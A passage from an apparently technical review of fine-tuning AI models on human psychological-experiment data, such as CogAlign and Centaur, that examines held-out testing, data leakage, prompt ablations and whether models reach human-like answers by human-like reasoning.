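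The same problem affects their evidence that CogAlign made the models' internal representations more human-like. They used representational similarity analysis to compare Qwen3-VL-4B with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. At each location in the brain, they subtracted the untrained model's score from the trained model's. The resulting maps show higher scores after training for all four people, especially in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

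Before drawing the maps, however, E and colleagues replaced every negative change with a value just above zero, so the maps can show improvement but never decline. If training had changed the scores only by random noise, about half of the locations would still appear to improve. They say that the negative values were tiny and came from computational noise, but they don't report the size of the positive values for comparison. Maps that kept the negative values, alongside maps from a copy of the model trained only on the ordinary examples, would show whether the human choices brought the model any closer to the brain.

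## Testing whether the gain carries over to new tasks

E and colleagues trained their CogAlign models on odd-one-out choices and tested them on more odd-one-out choices, probably about the same objects. Such a test can show that the training worked, but a model used in place of people has to predict their answers in experiments nobody has run yet. Researchers can estimate how well it would do this only by testing it on something left out of its training data, and the result depends heavily on what was left out.

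### Five kinds of held-out test

The tests below run roughly from easiest to hardest, with block towers as the example.

| What is new | Example | What success shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Other people judge the towers used in training | The model learned more than one group's quirks | It may have memorised the usual answer to each tower |
| Items | New towers from the same simulator | It can judge towers that were missing from training | It may depend on details of the simulator's pictures |
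| Appearance or wording | Photographs of towers, or the same question in other words | It doesn't depend on one look or phrasing | It may be able to answer only this question |
| Task structure | Picking the most stable of three towers | It can handle different options or rules | The old cue may still work |
| Task | Predicting what falls if someone removes a block | The gain extends beyond the task it learned | The tasks may share an answer format or a simple habit |

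In the block-tower study, agreement with people survived the change from simulated to photographed towers but not the change to pyramids.

A model can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason if information about the test data reached it during training, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model is 60% accurate on new items, but one in five test items also appeared in training and the model memorised those answers. It will score 68%. Leakage can be harder to spot when researchers split one person's trials between the training and test sets, because the model can learn, for example, that this person nearly always presses the left key. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all of a person's trials in the same set. For a test on new tasks, they have to keep whole experiments, and any close copies of them, out of the training set.

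Pretraining data can also include test data, so Wu and colleagues checked whether models could name CogGym's papers from memory. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps, since both had the same pretraining, but fine-tuning could make it easier for the model to use test data from pretraining.

### Centaur, the largest test

The largest test of human-judgment fine-tuning used only text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.68 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. Centaur later did worse on CogGym than the assistant version of Llama.

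Each training example is a transcript of one participant's whole session. In a typical transcript, the participant chooses between slot machines B and C, presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing. The loss covers only the participant's choices, so Centaur doesn't learn to write instructions or outcomes. The team compressed Llama's weights to four bits each and added LoRA matrices of rank 8, which have 0.15% as many weights as the original model. Training took one pass through the data and about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting.

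The table shows the negative log-likelihood of people's choices in the main tests. The specialised models are cognitive models that psychologists built for particular kinds of task, such as prospect theory for choices between gambles.

| What was new | Experiment | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Psych-101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Wording | Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
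| Task structure | Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Task | Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

To test Centaur on new people, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur also beat the specialised models in almost every experiment. This is strong evidence that it can predict new people's choices, but because the split was by participant, the new people in many experiments would have faced the same problems as those in the training set. The study has no separate test of new problems.

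The specialised models were also at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person, whereas here everyone shared the same settings. Centaur could adjust to a participant by reading the earlier choices in the session. When Binz and colleagues withheld those choices in two experiments, Centaur only matched the specialised models, reaching roughly half the estimated noise ceiling. With the earlier choices it exceeded the ceiling, which doesn't account for patterns across successive choices.

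### New wording, new rules and new subjects

The two-step task is a standard test of whether people plan ahead or repeat the choice that was last rewarded. A first choice usually leads to one of two places, where a second choice may bring a reward. In Psych-101, spaceships take the player to planets. In the new version, magic carpets replaced the spaceships, and Centaur predicted people's choices better than both Llama and the specialised model. The rules stayed the same, so this result shows only that Centaur didn't depend on the spaceships.

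The team changed the rules by using a task with three options. Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so Centaur only had to interpolate between familiar cases. The specialised model, which was fitted to a two-option task, scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing. Its poor score makes Centaur's lead look larger than it would against a specialised model fitted to a three-option task.

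The logic test, with questions based on a law school admission exam, came from a domain that the team had deliberately kept out of training. But *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) lists a grammar test from the same paper among the experiments in Psych-101, so the logic test was less new than its domain suggests. In the grammar test, people answered multiple-choice questions and estimated their own performance. If the logic test had the same format, Centaur could have learned both the format and how people assess themselves from the grammar test. Fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.55 on the grammar test and by 0.27 on the logic test, so about half of the gain carried over.

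Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more experiments that were missing from its training data. It beat Llama on all six, but with thousands of responses per experiment, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The published test statistics imply very different effect sizes:

| Experiment | Centaur's gain over Llama (d) |
|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.49 |
| Economic games | 0.26 |
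| Learning which items bring rewards | 0.25 |
| Learning categories | 0.19 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.06 |
| Long sequences of decisions | 0.03 (not significant) |

In the later Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues found an average gain of d = 0.28 on tasks outside Centaur's training set, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true average is probably between about 0.1 and 0.5. This estimate is more informative than any single test because it averages over experiments. The gain is more than twice the size of the average loss from instruction tuning.

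However, this evidence isn't fully independent. The hundred or so experiments that Psych-201 added include all nine from Centaur's original tests on unseen tasks. They also include five versions of the two-step task and many other tasks in which people learn which option gives the most reward. If these count as new tasks, part of the average gain comes from tasks that closely resemble the training data.

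### From psychology to computer code

A test in another field is less open to that objection. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur and untuned Llama on nine published studies of how people understand computer code. Participants did tasks such as predicting what a program would print or rating how readable it was. Centaur predicted their responses better, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.63 compared with Llama's 1.85, a gain of d = 0.17. It did significantly better on seven studies and slightly worse on one. Nearly half of the responses came from one study of readability, but the average gain is still about 0.19 when each study has equal weight.

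Some of this gain may come from learning how participants type their answers. Negative log-likelihood penalises a model for giving probability to tokens that aren't valid answers. If an untuned model gives 10% of its probability to such tokens, it scores 0.11 worse on every response, even if it divides the rest correctly between the valid answers. That would be half of the difference between Centaur and Llama on the code studies.

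Two results suggest that the answer format matters. When Lehmen and colleagues removed the code, the task description and the earlier answers, Centaur's lead grew sharply, which they attribute to its training on many experiments with single-character answers. On the odd-one-out task in Psych-101, untuned Llama scored 1.14, which is worse than guessing. But Centaur must have learned more than the format, because removing just the code or just the task description shrank its lead from 0.17 to about 0.13, so it made better use of both than Llama did. Researchers could measure how much the format contributes by rescaling each model's probabilities over the valid answers before comparing the models.

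### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

Nearly all of these scores measure how well Centaur predicts a choice when it is given the participant's real earlier choices. To simulate a new participant, it has to generate the whole session from its own choices, and a model that predicts well can still simulate poorly.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap after 50 of 100 trials. A participant starts with the first machine and switches once, soon after the swap. A model that ignores the rewards and repeats the previous choice with probability 0.95 would fit this participant very well, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.08. But in a simulation, the same model would switch about once every 20 trials, whether or not the machine was paying out.

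Namazova and colleagues ran a task like this one and found that Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama but responded more weakly to the swap when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's simulated choices were closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data came from a simple learning model instead of people, so the test can't show exactly how far either model was from human behaviour. But people do switch within several trials of such a swap, so the runs without a switch were clearly unlike human behaviour.

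A second task, the horizon task, did use human data. After some trial rounds, people choose between two slot machines either once or six times. When they have six choices left, they are more willing to try the machine that looks worse, because what they learn may help them later. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur's simulated choices, although Centaur had been trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did.

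Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Different patterns of choice could produce similar earnings, but the two teams' results on exploration are hard to reconcile. Applying both teams' measures to the same simulated sessions would show whether the conflict comes from the measures or from the way each team ran the model.

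Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was missing from Centaur's training data. Participants have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck with old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A specialised model with four adjustable settings did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation. However, that model had been fitted to data from about 300 people doing the same test, so it was tested only on new people, while Centaur was tested on a new task. The result shows that Centaur can't yet replace a model fitted to data from the task itself, but not which would do better without such data.

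### Small models trained on the same data

Centaur's size matters little for predicting new people. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights on Psych-101. Fine-tuning improved scores on new people by an average of 0.19 for the eight models in their main comparison, which came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. After tuning, the largest Qwen3 model scored only 0.02 better than the smallest, despite having 23 times as many weights. With large enough LoRA matrices, a model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur.

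The models differed much more on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were missing from their training data:

| Negative log-likelihood | New people, familiar experiments | 18 unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight tuned models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight tuned models | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Best untuned model (Qwen3-14B) | 0.647 | 0.869 |

All fourteen tuned models beat the best untuned model at predicting the behavior of new people, but only three beat it on the unseen experiments. For many of the other eleven, training on 160 human experiments helped less on a new task than starting from a larger model. Fine-tuning didn't necessarily make the eleven worse, since most of them are much smaller than the best untuned model.

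Oh and Gobet conclude that researchers should choose a model's size with transfer to new tasks in mind. On the unseen experiments, a Qwen3 model ten times larger scored 0.118 better before fine-tuning, and its advantage was slightly smaller (0.104) afterward. Larger models probably start out with more knowledge of how people behave, but these results don't suggest that they carry more of the human-judgment training over to new tasks.

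### Variety, data, size or text?

Centaur's training transferred to new tasks and the block-tower training did not, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute this to any one difference. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments instead of one and on about a thousand times as many human answers. It also has ten times as many weights as the larger tower model, and its tasks included no pictures.

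Variety is a plausible explanation, because a habit that works in only one experiment does little to reduce the loss across 160. Nobody has tested this directly. When Oh and Gobet trained on smaller portions of Psych-101, they kept all 160 experiments in every portion, so they measured the effect of adding participants, not experiments. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same number of human answers, drawn from 1, 10, 40 or 160 experiments, then compare them on the same unseen tasks.

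Training on a variety of tasks is not enough to ensure that a model does well on new ones. Oh and Gobet also tested Socrates, a model that another team had trained on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. On most Psych-101 tasks, its smaller version scored between 12 and 17, where lower is better and guessing between two keys scores 0.69. A score of 14 means that the model gave the participant's actual response a probability of about one in a million. The model had probably learned a different answer format, so its scores are weak evidence of what it had learned about people.

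The amount of data looks less important, at least when the model is tested on new people. As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants, their largest model gained less each time, from 0.016 at the first doubling to 0.008 at the fourth. They didn't measure how the amount of data affects performance on unseen tasks.

Text probably makes transfer easier too. Participants in the odd-one-out task saw photographs, but Centaur gets only the objects' names, such as "tablet", "fox" and "vent". It therefore can't misidentify an object in a photograph, and a word means much the same from one experiment to the next. A model that judges block towers has to find the edges of the blocks first, and what it learns may depend on how the simulator draws them. Binz and colleagues also included only experiments that they could describe in words without losing much, which excludes most tasks where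 the main difficulty is visual.

Researchers could replace the pictures of towers and pyramids with text that gives the width and position of every block. If a model trained on the tower descriptions did well on the pyramid descriptions, the pictures would have been the main obstacle. If it failed again, the narrow training would be the more likely cause.

### The missing multimodal model

No one appears to have published a multimodal model trained on many human experiments. CogAlign comes closest, but its human data came from a single task, and E and colleagues didn't test it on a second task with human answers. Its results therefore can't show whether learning how people judge similarity helps a model predict other human judgments, such as whom people will blame for an accident.

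Binz and colleagues describe a multimodal collection of experiments as a long-term goal. CogGym's image and video experiments, which already share one format, could be a starting point. A team could train a model on the experiments about physical events and causes, then test it on those about other minds, after removing any that reuse pictures from the training set. The untuned model would need the same instructions about how to answer. Otherwise, the tuned model might score higher only because it had learned the answer format.

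## Telling copied answers from shared reasoning

A model could predict people's answers even on an entirely new task without reasoning the way people do. How it reaches its answers matters even to researchers who only need simulated answers, because a match based on shared reasoning is more likely to hold in a new situation than one based on a cue in the old data.

### Why matching answers can't identify a procedure

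Suppose a simulator can produce only 20 different towers, and a model gives the usual human answer on the 12 that researchers test. If each tower has two possible answers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to answer the other eight, and the test results are consistent with all of them. Testing another tower halves that number, but a real simulator can produce far more towers than anyone could test.

Even knowing the model's answer to every tower wouldn't show whether it reasons as people do, because different procedures can give the same answers, as quicksort and bubblesort do. A stored list of every tower with its usual human answer would match people perfectly without any reasoning about blocks. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like answers the "ascription fallacy". They gave language models with no special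 training the two-step task, which Binz and colleagues had used to test Centaur on new wording. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur when given a description of the task's structure to look up. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the fits were equal, but it makes Centaur's score on this task weak evidence of human-like planning.

Successful predictions on new kinds of items rule out some procedures. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model judges overhang as people do, and another is that it counts blocks. If a correct prediction has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.8, and five independent successes multiply them by about 19. But if success is equally likely under both hypotheses, no number of successes changes the odds. Researchers therefore learn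 most from towers for which the hypotheses predict different results, such as tall, straight ones and short ones with a badly placed block.

This works only for rival procedures that researchers have thought of and that give different answers in at least some cases. If two procedures always give the same answers, researchers need evidence about their steps to tell them apart.

How closely a model's steps must match people's depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. For block towers, a more useful standard than an exact match is that the model uses the same information as people, such as how far each block juts out, and combines it in roughly the same way.

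In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) apply a standard that Centaur can't meet, the philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn's "strong equivalence", which requires two systems to share a procedure and not just its results. They argue that Centaur reads a text and predicts the next token in all 160 of its experiments, so no two of them are different tasks for it. That description is too coarse to decide whether Centaur shares a procedure with people, because at the same level of detail a person in any of those experiments just turns what they see into key presses. Orr and colleagues do usefully observe, though, that Centaur is predicting how a story about a participant continues rather than taking part in an experiment.

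### Changing the instructions

Researchers can find out what information a model uses by taking some of it away. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task information in Centaur's prompts from the participant's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models when the prompt contained no task information, but it did poorly on other tasks when it lacked the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's sequences of choices. A tendency to repeat the last choice would be one such pattern.

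Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and changed the prompt in three ways:

- **No instructions:** Centaur got only the descriptions of the trials, including the participant's choices and their results.
- **Misleading instructions:** An order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text said, replaced the real instructions.
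- **Choices only:** Centaur got nothing except the list of keys the participant had pressed.

When given no instructions or misleading ones, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks and untuned Llama on two. When given only the choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

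Their evidence doesn't fully support this. In one of the tasks, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and each trial describes the tree, the choice and the points it earned. A careful reader could work out the aim from a few such trials, so doing well without instructions isn't evidence of a shortcut. The misleading instruction is also a poor test, because Centaur predicts what a participant will do, and the transcript shows a participant who hasn't been following that instruction. A person asked to predict the next key would therefore ignore it too.

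The choices-only result is harder to dismiss, because nobody could work out the task from a list of keys. But Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the full prompt, so it does use the missing information. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that tests on four tasks don't refute the broader programme but do shift the burden of proof.

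A better test would change the instructions in a way that changes what people do. In the garden task, researchers could ask new participants to plant the trees that grow worst. They could then check whether Centaur's predictions reverse in the first few trials, before the participants' choices reveal the new goal.

### Removing what participants saw

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on the eight main models they had trained on Centaur's data, using 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives a reduced prompt:

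retention = (ln k − NLL with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the negative log-likelihood for guessing. A retention of 1 means the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

| What the prompt contained | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
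| The possible answers, and trials with vague phrases such as "some points" instead of details | −0.12 |
| The possible answers and the earlier choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing the details of what participants saw and were told did a great deal of harm. So on average, these models rely on more than the sequence of choices. Xie and Zhu's finding held for two of the tasks that Oh and Gobet also tested, but not for the average task.

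A model with no useful information could still guess and get a retention of 0, so a negative figure means that it was confidently wrong, probably because nothing in its training looked like these prompts. Part of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar text. The formula also exaggerates losses on tasks where the model barely beat guessing. If prediction error on a two-option task rises from 0.60 to 0.80, where guessing gives 0.69, retention is −1.15. To measure how much the earlier choices alone can predict, researchers would have to train another copy of the model on only those choices.

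A model can rely on the details without reasoning about them as people do. For example, a model that used the rule "repeat the last choice if it earned points, otherwise switch" would need the feedback, so it would also fail when the feedback became vague.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. In the odd-one-out task, each triplet is independent of the last, so the order shouldn't matter, and the tuned models' predictions hardly changed. Their predictions did change in a second task, where participants chose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Both results are consistent with a model understanding the tasks, but they also have simpler explanations. A model that made no use of the earlier triplets would be equally unaffected by their order, and shuffling the second task creates sequences of offers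 that could never occur, which might disrupt any model's predictions.

### A memory no person has

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on abilities with well-known human limits. O'Grady (2025) describes the results in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a *Science* news report. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and the right prompt could make it respond in one millisecond.

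The memory result is the more informative of the two. Centaur produces text, so its response time is presumably just a number in a transcript, which no one would expect to show how long a decision took. But memory affects many of the tasks in its training data. A person learning which slot machine pays best forgets some of the earlier results, whereas Centaur's input contains the whole session. Centaur can learn to choose as forgetful people do without forgetting anything. It could then give the same answers as people in ordinary sessions but different answers when a task puts more strain on memory, as the long lists of digits did.

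In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) also argue that even a model without such failures would explain nothing about the mind. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one but works differently inside.

Marcel Binz, one of Centaur's creators, told *Science* that researchers could still use the model to try out experiments before running them on people, or to develop new theories. In the original paper, Binz and colleagues did the latter by looking for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler theory missed, then revising the theory. The revised version, in which people combine several rules of thumb, had an estimated probability of 0.83 of being the most common among the participants. Centaur doesn't have to reason like a person to be useful in this way, but the patterns it finds do have to be relevant to the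 theory. The evidence about shortcuts therefore matters here. If Centaur predicts a choice only because the participant keeps pressing the same key, the theory's failure to predict that choice may reveal little about how people weigh their options.

The later gain on unseen tasks, which Binz and colleagues describe as a substantial degree of generalisation, counts against the idea that Centaur merely memorised its training data, but it doesn't show that Centaur generalises by the same steps as people. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, while the later *Nature* paper uses the idea only in its conclusion and doesn't state it as a strong claim.

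### Doing the same with pictures

Another problem with Centaur, according to Orr and colleagues, is that people never did the text versions of the tasks it read. Multimodal models allow a fairer comparison because researchers can show the same pictures to models and people, then alter the pictures for both.

Pairing each question with the picture of a different tower is safer than removing the picture. Removal is the simplest alteration, but a blank image could disrupt a model's answers as much as a strange prompt would. Any agreement with people that remains after the swap must come from the model's general answering habits, such as how often it answers Yes.

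To test whether the block-tower model just counts blocks, researchers could change this test to swap pictures only between towers of the same height. They would then compare the model's answers to the swapped pictures with people's answers to the original ones. If the model's error consistency with people stayed near 0.35, the number of blocks and the model's general answering tendencies would be enough to explain the score. If the score fell towards zero, the model must have been using something else in each picture. This test would require no further training or new human answers.

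Researchers can also change one feature at a time, if they know how people respond to the change. Suppose 30% of people expect a certain tower to fall. The share rises to 70% when the top block is moved outwards and stays at 30% when the block changes colour. A model whose answers shift in the same way responds to the same information as people. A model that goes from 30% to 45% when the block moves and to 50% when the colour changes does not respond to the same information, even if it agrees with people on most ordinary towers. Researchers should check that the model can detect the difference between the pictures before attributing the mismatch to its reasoning, for instance by asking it how far the block sticks out.

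Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, found a clear case of such a difference. They asked people and four multimodal models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count up to eight overlapping shapes. Giving each shape its own colour made the models much more accurate but didn't make people significantly faster or more accurate. The researchers suggest that distinct colours let a model identify each shape in words ("the red one, the blue one"), which people don't need to do.

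### Comparing the steps

The second kind of test looks at how a session unfolds. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three multimodal agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each agent did the whole set 50 times, working from screenshots of the web pages that people used. Two of the researchers, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, had also worked on Centaur.

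For each task, the team calculated an overall score, such as accuracy or points earned, and several process features. In a gambling task, these include how often a participant stays with an option after a win and how often they switch after a loss. In a memory task, they include whether a participant remembers the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' overall scores did not differ significantly from people's. The team trained a classifier for each task to tell human sessions from agent sessions using only the process features. On those 13 tasks, these classifiers had an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for classifiers that used only the overall scores. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen human session as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent session. It is 0.5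 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

The team chose these 13 tasks because the scores were similar, which almost guarantees an AUC near 0.5, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.55 is less impressive than it looks. The important result is the 0.88, which shows that people and agents can do equally well on a task and still behave differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart.

Some of that difference has nothing to do with reasoning. Some features measure how precisely a participant clicks or how smoothly the cursor moves. An agent that returns coordinates for a program to click will differ from a person with a mouse, however it chose its answer. Other features are just more detailed scores, such as accuracy at each level of difficulty. A classifier needs only one reliable difference to do well, so the AUC doesn't measure how much of the process differs. A useful comparison would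 be how well the same method separates two groups of people who may also approach a task differently, such as beginners and experts.

### Training a model on the steps

If process features separate models from people, researchers can also train models to match those features. Rmus and colleagues tried this on three tasks they could describe in text, so that they could include Centaur. In the Iowa Gambling Task, participants draw cards from four decks with different risks and rewards. In the Information Sampling Task, they pay to uncover numbers before judging which of two rows has the higher average. The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which Centaur had done poorly in the study by Namazova and colleagues.

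The team fine-tuned five models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, in two ways. One version learned only to predict each choice a person made. The other also had to match people's average process features across a simulated session:

L = CE + λ Σ wₖ [(fₖ − μₖ)/σₖ]²

CE is the cross-entropy loss on people's choices, and fₖ is the model's value for feature k. μₖ and σₖ are people's mean and standard deviation for that feature, while λ and wₖ set how much the features count. For example, if a model has just drawn from deck C and gives C a probability of 0.30 on the next draw, its tendency to repeat itself on that draw is 0.30. If its average for the session were also 0.30, and people averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, this feature would add 1 to the sum before weighting.

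The table shows how far each model's process features were from people's, measured by the average absolute effect size (d), so lower numbers mean a closer match. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over the five sizes. The left-out features are those the second kind of training didn't use.

| Model | Main features, same task | Left-out features, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
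| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | | |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | | |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.40 | |
| Trained on people's choices | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Trained on choices and features | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Centaur was much closer to people than the three agents were, although these features were not mentioned in its training. This is better evidence than a good prediction score, because Centaur had to generate whole sessions from its own choices. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the agents worked from screenshots and Centaur from text. The smallest untrained Qwen model had a distance of 0.86, lower than any of the agents' distances. Centaur also did worse than its average suggests on the card-sorting task, which was missing from its training data. Its distance there was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

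Training on the features worked very well for those features. The distance was 0.22, which is close to the best possible result, since two samples of this size from the same population would differ by about 0.1 by chance. But the benefit almost disappeared on other features of the same task, where the distances were 0.36 and 0.38. On a second measure, which also accounts for how much sessions vary, the models trained only on choices did better (0.30 against 0.40). On a new task, neither group of models came as close to people as Centaur had.

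The models had therefore learned to reproduce particular statistics of human behaviour rather than a general human way of deciding. A feature such as switching after a loss summarises choices, and a model can copy it just as it can copy an answer. Once researchers train a model on a feature, a match on that feature is no longer evidence of shared reasoning. Because the training targeted only people's averages, a model could also match them without behaving like any individual.

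### Tasks that take people longer

Response times give evidence about the steps people take to reach an answer, which a model can't copy just by choosing the same answers. In the study by Budny and colleagues, people and models also looked for the odd shape among six, using 37 geometric concepts such as parallel lines and right angles. The models were less accurate on concepts that took people longer (r = −0.73). In another task, people and models judged whether two rotated characters were the same or mirror images. As the angle between the characters grew, people took longer but lost only a little accuracy, while the models became much less accurate. For angles up to 90°, the correlation between people's response times and the models' accuracy was −0.88.

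Budny and colleagues explain this by a lack of serial processing, the ability to examine or transform parts of a picture one after another. In their account, people take more steps on harder problems and the models don't. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because problems that are hard for any reason tend to slow people down and cause errors in models. People's and models' accuracy also correlated strongly (0.75) on the geometric concepts.

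Giving models extra steps provides more direct evidence. Models trained to reason in words counted separate shapes of different colours almost perfectly (99.7%), but did not improve significantly on overlapping shapes. With tools for cropping and rotating pictures, OpenAI's o3 became nearly perfect on the rotation task and perfect at counting separate shapes, but did no better on overlapping ones. So extra steps helped when a model could name the shapes or isolate them with a tool. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count overlapping shapes much better.

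The rotation result also shows why accuracy isn't enough. A program can rotate a picture by 80° as quickly as by 10°, while people need longer for the larger angle. A model with such a tool could give the same answers as people without rotating the picture gradually, as people's response times suggest they do. If researchers use the length of a model's written reasoning as a rough counterpart to response time, they should check whether it also grows with the angle.

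### Which evidence would count

| Finding | What it makes less likely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with people on new items | It memorised the answers | A cue that happens to go with people's answers |
| The model writes human-like reasons | Very little | It learned to write the reasons separately from choosing the answers |
| Its internal states resemble brain activity | It represents the items in an entirely different way | Both reflect obvious features of the same pictures |
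| Its answers change when people's do, and only then | It uses a different cue | It combines the same information differently |
| Its process features match people's without training on them | It copied only the final answers | The features follow from predicting each choice well |
| It slows down or fails under the same added difficulty | It has no comparable limits | The difficulty affects it for another reason |

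The second and third findings, on written reasons and brain activity, are the weakest. Written reasons are evidence of how a model reached its answer only if changing the information they mention also changes the answer, and the reasons in CogAlign's training data did not come from the participants. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without task-specific fine-tuning could also match brain scans well, so a close match doesn't show that training on human answers made a model think more like a person.

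The fourth finding would be the strongest single piece of evidence, because the experimenter can choose changes for which rival explanations predict different answers. The evidence is stronger still if researchers write down their predictions first and keep the altered items out of training. A failure is often easier to interpret than a success. If a model clearly detects a change that sways people but its answers stay the same, it isn't using that information the way people do.

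Researchers could use block towers for a combined test of the model trained on people's answers and the copy trained on correct ones. They would choose towers for which counting blocks and judging their positions give different answers, then show each tower to new participants and both models, once sharp and once slightly blurred. Blurring makes positions harder to judge, so people who rely on them should become less sure about towers that had seemed clearly stable or unstable. A model that counts blocks should give nearly the same answers as long as it can still count them. If only the model trained on people's answers shifted as people did, it probably learned from those answers how to use positions. If both models shifted that way, training on correct answers would have been enough to teach this.
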